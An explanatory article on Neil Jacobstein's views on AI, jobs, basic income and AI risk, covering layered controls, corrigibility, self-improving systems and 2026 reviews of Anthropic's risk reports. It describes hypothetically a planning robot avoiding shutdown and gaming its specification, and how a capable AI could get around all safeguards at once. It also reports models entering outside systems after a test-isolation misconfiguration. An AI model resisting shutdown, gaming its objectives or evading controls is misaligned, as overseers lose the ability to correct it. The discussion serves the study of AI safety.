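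Dated talks and interviews by Jacobstein on these subjects are hard to find after the Munich interview of September 2018. An undated topic sheet from his speakers' bureau, Leading Authorities, must be several years later, because it offers talks on generative AI. It is marketing copy, not his own words, but it suggests his views had changed little. According to the sheet, he predicts millions of new jobs and considers the ratio of new jobs to displaced ones the real issue. The sheet keeps only the slower doubling time of two years. It also offers a discussion of the "potential incentive pitfalls" of universal basic income, a subject mostly brushed aside in the 2015 essay.

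### The "round-off error"

Jacobstein wrote that exponential technologies would create so much wealth that the cost of a basic income for people without jobs "could be considered a round-off error". He gave no figures. The table uses rounded US figures for 2025, when the economy produced about $30 trillion. The basic income in it is $16,000 a year, close to the federal poverty line for a person living alone.

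| Who receives it | People | Yearly cost | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officially unemployed | 7 million | $110 billion | 0.4% |
| The unemployed, if a quarter of workers also lost their jobs | 47 million | $750 billion | 2.5% |
| All adults | 270 million | $4.3 trillion | 14% |

His claim was right for the people who were unemployed in 2025, even without AI. Ordinary growth of 2% adds about $600 billion to the economy each year, more than five times the cost. The official unemployment count leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but including them would not change the result much.

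A universal payment, by contrast, would cost about three-fifths of annual federal spending and use up all the economic growth of about seven ordinary years. The net cost would be lower, since taxes could take the money back from people who don't need it, but it would still be too large to call a rounding error. Jacobstein used that phrase only for payments to people without jobs. Those payments, however, have the worst incentive problem, because a person who takes a job loses them.

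The middle row is closest to the future he was worried about. The cost is still modest relative to the whole economy, but the government would have to raise the money while its revenue from wages was falling, and most federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes. An office worker who had earned $80,000 would also be living on a fifth of that. The ability to afford the payment is then less in question than the ability to tax the owners of the machines, a barrier Jacobstein named but did not resolve.

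Jacobstein told SingularityHub in 2015 that he expected large-scale basic income in progressive countries within five to ten years, so by 2025 at the latest. This did not happen, and no large country pays all its adults enough to live on. Swiss voters rejected a basic income by more than three to one in 2016. Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people in 2017 and 2018, and then stopped. The Marshall Islands, a very small country, began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter in late 2025. Alaska has paid residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

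His remark about trainwrecks may explain why. Unemployment stayed low in most rich countries before and after the pandemic, so governments had no crisis to respond to. But that means his forecast depended on either mass unemployment by 2025 or governments acting before it came, and he had said that governments rarely act early.

### The white-collar warning after ChatGPT

A version of the job problem has since appeared in the part of the economy where Jacobstein expected it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examines US payroll records from the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers held steady or grew.

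These figures support his warning about office work, but not his fear that job losses would outpace job creation overall, since total US employment kept growing over the same period. The losses also look different from the "job destruction" he described, because they fell on people at the start of their careers rather than on the whole workforce.

AI is one of several possible causes. Many companies, especially in technology, hired far more people than they needed in 2021 and 2022, then let their headcount fall gradually. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, which made expansion more expensive. Some firms moved office work abroad after learning to manage people remotely during the pandemic.

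US job openings were already falling during 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which is evidence against AI as the original cause of weak hiring. AI may still have kept hiring low after the other pressures eased. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing occupations within the same firms, which should cancel out influences that affect a whole company, such as interest rates. The decline among young workers remained. The comparison can't rule out all other causes, because over-hiring was worst in software, which is also one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

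## His views on AI risk and control

Jacobstein worried about people losing control of AI as well as losing jobs to it. He set out his views in November 2014 at Summit Europe, a Singularity University conference. The record of the talk is a summary published by SingularityHub, the university's own news site.

According to SingularityHub, Jacobstein considered existing AI useful and not necessarily dangerous, and thought superintelligence was still out of reach. But he thought a malevolent superintelligence was a realistic possibility, and that people would be morally responsible for such a system, as they are for their children. He therefore wanted engineers to test powerful AI on isolated machines and give it layered controls. He had already recommended the same approach, using several independent safeguards, for replicators.

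Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the usual defence of taking precautions against AI that nobody can build yet. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and the chance of AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks only has to be more than negligible to justify some research. Experts also have a poor record of judging which technologies are impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good argument for research, which is cheap. It is less helpful for precautions with larger downsides, such as delaying a useful product, because whether those are justified depends on the size of the risk.

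### A dozen layers

Jacobstein told New Atlas, a technology news site, that things could go wrong even "with the best of intentions", so a system needs "multiple, perhaps a dozen, layered, redundant control systems". The interview took place at a Singularity University summit in New Zealand, which the university paid for the reporter to attend. It is undated but probably comes from late 2016, because the reporter mentions a recent remark that Stephen Hawking made in October of that year.

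How much a dozen layers would help depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all twelve fail together once in a trillion times. But suppose a single cause, such as a wrong assumption by engineers who worked on every layer, disables them all one time in a hundred. The whole system then fails about that often, and adding a thirteenth layer makes almost no difference.

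A very capable AI could look for a way around all the safeguards at once. Jacobstein had already conceded in the 2006 Foresight Guidelines that a determined adversary could get past most of the controls on a replicator, and a malevolent superintelligence would be more capable than any human adversary. Layered controls therefore protect well against accidents in ordinary systems but much less well against such a superintelligence, which was the machine that worried him most.

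In practice, isolating a machine depends on somebody setting it up correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

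In January 2015, Jacobstein attended a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organised it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) dates the meeting to 2–5 January and lists sessions on the economy, human-level AI and the law. Another session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt with the idea that an AI able to improve itself might do so faster and faster. The session's speakers included Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had just published a book on superintelligence.

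In his 2015 essay on the future of work, Jacobstein wrote that more than 40 AI researchers attended. Nearly 80 people, including him, are identified in the group photograph, a higher number because economists, lawyers and philosophers also came. The organisers excluded journalists and barred anyone from sharing a participant's statements without permission. Jacobstein is not listed in the programme as a speaker or panellist, so what he said there is not public.

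The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists Jacobstein among its prominent signatories. The institute released it on 11 January, according to Galef (2015) in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. A research agenda of the same title, by Russell and colleagues, accompanied it. The signatories wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 11,000 people eventually signed, and Musk later gave $10 million for research grants.

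Signing was a modest commitment, since the letter did not ask anyone to slow down. Its signers included Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wanted governments to halt advanced AI. Jacobstein's essay is better evidence of what he thought. The magazine had asked for views on work, but he put AI safety before jobs. He wanted people to reduce the probability of harm and to become able to respond to it "in machine time", which rules out any safeguard that depends on a person noticing a problem and deciding how to respond.

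### The four research areas

Jacobstein listed four research areas from the letter: verification, validation, security and control. A robot vacuum cleaner, an example Russell and colleagues took from a standard AI textbook, can illustrate all four.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification tells a robot to pick up as much dirt as possible, engineers would try to prove that it does so under certain assumptions, such as that the floor has no stairs. Engineers have proved that some conventional software meets its specification, including seL4, the core of an operating system. AI is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the environment it will work in, and because a system that learns may behave differently after they have checked it.

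Validation means checking that the specification produces the behaviour people want. If the robot can empty its own container, it can repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again, meeting its specification perfectly while leaving the floor dirty. A better specification would measure how clean the floor is, but the robot could meet that one by keeping the family out of the room. Nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check against.

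For security, Jacobstein wanted protection against tampering "from within or without". A burglar who got into the robot through the home network might use its map and camera to find out when the house was empty. The protection would also cover tampering by a dishonest employee at the manufacturer.

Control is the ability to take command again after something has gone wrong. A vacuum cleaner needs little more than an off switch, but a system that can plan is harder to control. A cleaning robot cannot clean while it is off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to avoid being switched off. A task and the ability to foresee what would interrupt it are enough to create that reason, even without malevolence. Researchers call a system that does not resist correction "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought research on building one looked tractable.

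In his essay, Jacobstein defined control as "building in redundant pathways to re-establish control". Russell and colleagues had defined it more generally, as keeping meaningful human control over a system in operation. The emphasis on redundancy seems to be Jacobstein's own, and it fits the layered controls he had recommended two months before the workshop.

### Systems that improve themselves

Jacobstein singled out self-improving AI as a particular challenge. If the vacuum cleaner rewrote its own software every night, the owner could infer little about today's robot from yesterday's verification. The robot could try to prove that each new version is safe before installing it, but to rely on the new version's reasoning, the old one would have to prove that this reasoning is sound. The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove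 its own consistency. The old version therefore has no straightforward way to prove the soundness of a successor that reasons as it does. Russell and colleagues did not know whether researchers could overcome this problem.

The AI systems of 2026 do not rely on formal proofs of this kind. Their developers have the more basic problem that their tests of each new version cover only situations somebody thought to try.

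Many AI researchers doubted that rapid self-improvement would happen. Russell and colleagues quote a 2008–09 panel set up by AAAI, the society whose applications conference Jacobstein had chaired. The panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on how complex systems might behave unexpectedly. Jacobstein's mix of optimism and concern was therefore close to the mainstream of his profession.

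### His reasons for optimism

Jacobstein told New Atlas that people had "a reasonable shot at managing the downside risk". His main reason was that far more people want to build up civilisation than tear it down, so the builders have more intellect and computing power. He repeated this in an undated Leading Authorities podcast, *Neil Jacobstein On Using AI To Build A Better World*, and added that AI systems should watch for malicious behaviour and try to prevent it.

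Builders probably outnumber people who want to cause harm, which supports Jacobstein's view but doesn't settle the matter. If one person in a million wanted to cause a disaster, a technology with a billion users would have a thousand such people. They would need to find only one weakness, so the defenders have to protect everything. The builders' greater resources help only if they spend enough of them on defence.

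Jacobstein's model for defence was antivirus software, where he saw a "predator/prey cycle" in which attackers and defenders keep improving. He described viruses and worms as "snippets of AI", but most are ordinary programs that follow fixed instructions, so experience with them is of little help in containing a system that can plan. The comparison also suggests how much harm he was prepared to accept, because antivirus companies often update their software only after a new virus has infected somebody. That delay is tolerable when the victim can restore a backup, but it would not be if the first attack killed millions of people.

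Good intentions also protect only against misuse. The designers of the vacuum cleaner meant well but made a mistake in the specification. Jacobstein accepted this point when he asked for a dozen controls in case well-meaning people got something wrong. His argument about builders and destroyers therefore leaves out the mistakes that his own controls were meant to address.

His better argument concerned what he called baseline risk, the existing dangers that people have stopped noticing. In the podcast he gave the example of the more than 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, many of which he expected self-driving cars to prevent. He told New Atlas that people had grown used to the threat of nuclear war, climate change and the extinction of species, and that technology could reduce many such risks. On this view, holding AI back also leads to deaths that it could have prevented. The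 argument is strong for cars, because a manufacturer can correct a fault after the first crashes, but weaker for superintelligence, where there might be no chance to correct one.

### Who should answer for AI

In the New Atlas interview, Jacobstein again compared AI systems to children. He expected them to observe people and pick up their habits and morality, and he rejected the idea that engineers could make an AI moral forever by giving it a simple set of rules. This was a good guess about the language models that followed, which learn mostly from human writing. But they learn from the writing of millions of strangers, good and bad, and their developers then train them further, so any one owner's good example has little effect.

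For legal responsibility, he compared AI systems to employees rather than children. He thought the owners and deployers of AI should answer for their systems as a company answers for what its employees do on its behalf. This comparison fits his purpose better because parents' responsibility shrinks as a child grows up, and he did not want owners' responsibility to shrink as AI became more capable.

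Jacobstein said self-regulation would not be enough, but that new regulation "wouldn't be my first or second choice." He thought regulation was slow and tended to be written by lawyers who did not understand the technology. He preferred to enforce existing rules that hold companies and governments accountable. Enforcement works best when a company can pay for the harm it causes. A firm that causes a catastrophe may go bankrupt long before compensating the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. He also wanted transparency, but companies seldom publish damaging information about their products unless a law makes them.

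He thought OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded in December 2015, would do more good than harm, but he saw a risk because it "distributes powerful AIs all over the world". Such distribution can weaken layered controls, because someone who downloads a complete model can remove many of the safeguards the developer added, and the developer can't recall the copy. OpenAI later kept its most powerful models on its own computers and sold access to them.

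### The ten grand challenges of 2018

Jacobstein and 16 others wrote *The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (Yang, Bellingham and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in the journal whose editorial board he had joined two years earlier. They collected suggestions in an open online survey, and a panel of experts led by Guang-Zhong Yang of Imperial College London narrowed these to ten challenges, according to Fuge's report for Cosmos magazine, *The 10 "great challenges" for robots*.

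Seven of the challenges concern basic technologies, such as batteries, navigation and robot swarms. Two concern social and medical robots, and the tenth concerns ethics and security. *10 challenges for the future of robotics*, Kennerley's summary for Imperial, lists the main worries. Employers, courts and governments might use AI unethically, so the people who use robots must remain responsible for them. Robots could displace many workers. They may be useful for security, but only under firm regulation that prevents conflicts from escalating.

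Much of this matches what Jacobstein had said about accountability and jobs, but he did not write it alone. Two of his co-authors, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, are philosophers who specialise in the ethics of digital technology and may well have had more influence on the tenth challenge.

The paper also differs in emphasis from his 2014 talk. According to Fuge, the authors worried more about human ignorance than about superintelligence, and wrote that "humans, not technology, are both problem and solution". In the talk, Jacobstein had called a malevolent superintelligence a realistic possibility. The two views are compatible if superintelligence is far off, but they lead to different priorities. If people are the problem, the main remedies are laws and professional standards, whereas a machine that resists correction also needs technical controls.

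Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney who was not involved in the paper, agreed that ethics was one of the grand challenges of the coming decades, but he complained to Fuge that the list as a whole lacked vision and would not inspire young people to enter the field. He would have preferred goals such as a robot that looks for life on the solar system's moons, or one that washes and puts away the clothes on a teenager's floor. His complaint was about the list's ambition rather than its treatment of safety. Walsh's goals would also be easier to judge than the tenth challenge, which has no obvious point at which researchers could call it solved.

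### Calls for a pause

Remarks by Jacobstein on AI risk that can be dated to after 2018 are hard to find, although debate on the subject grew considerably. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. It is unclear whether Jacobstein signed either one, and not signing would not show that he opposed them.

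His earlier remarks suggest he would have had doubts. He told New Atlas that there was no longer any possibility of saying "something might go wrong, let's not do it". But he was talking about whether people could give up AI development as a whole, rather than whether they should, and neither proposal required them to give it up.

### How the controls looked in 2026

Jacobstein had hoped that research on safety and control would keep up with AI's abilities. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, gave a mixed assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right as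 of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Their reasoning is uncomfortably close to what Jacobstein said in 2014, when he thought AI was not necessarily dangerous and superintelligence was out of reach. Twelve years later, systems were far more capable, but the main protection was still that they could not do enough damage. That protection weakens as the models improve, which is when Jacobstein expected the layered controls to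 matter most.

The safety margin may be narrowest for the problem Jacobstein singled out, AI that improves itself. The closest existing thing is AI that speeds up AI research, which METR examined in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), after Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
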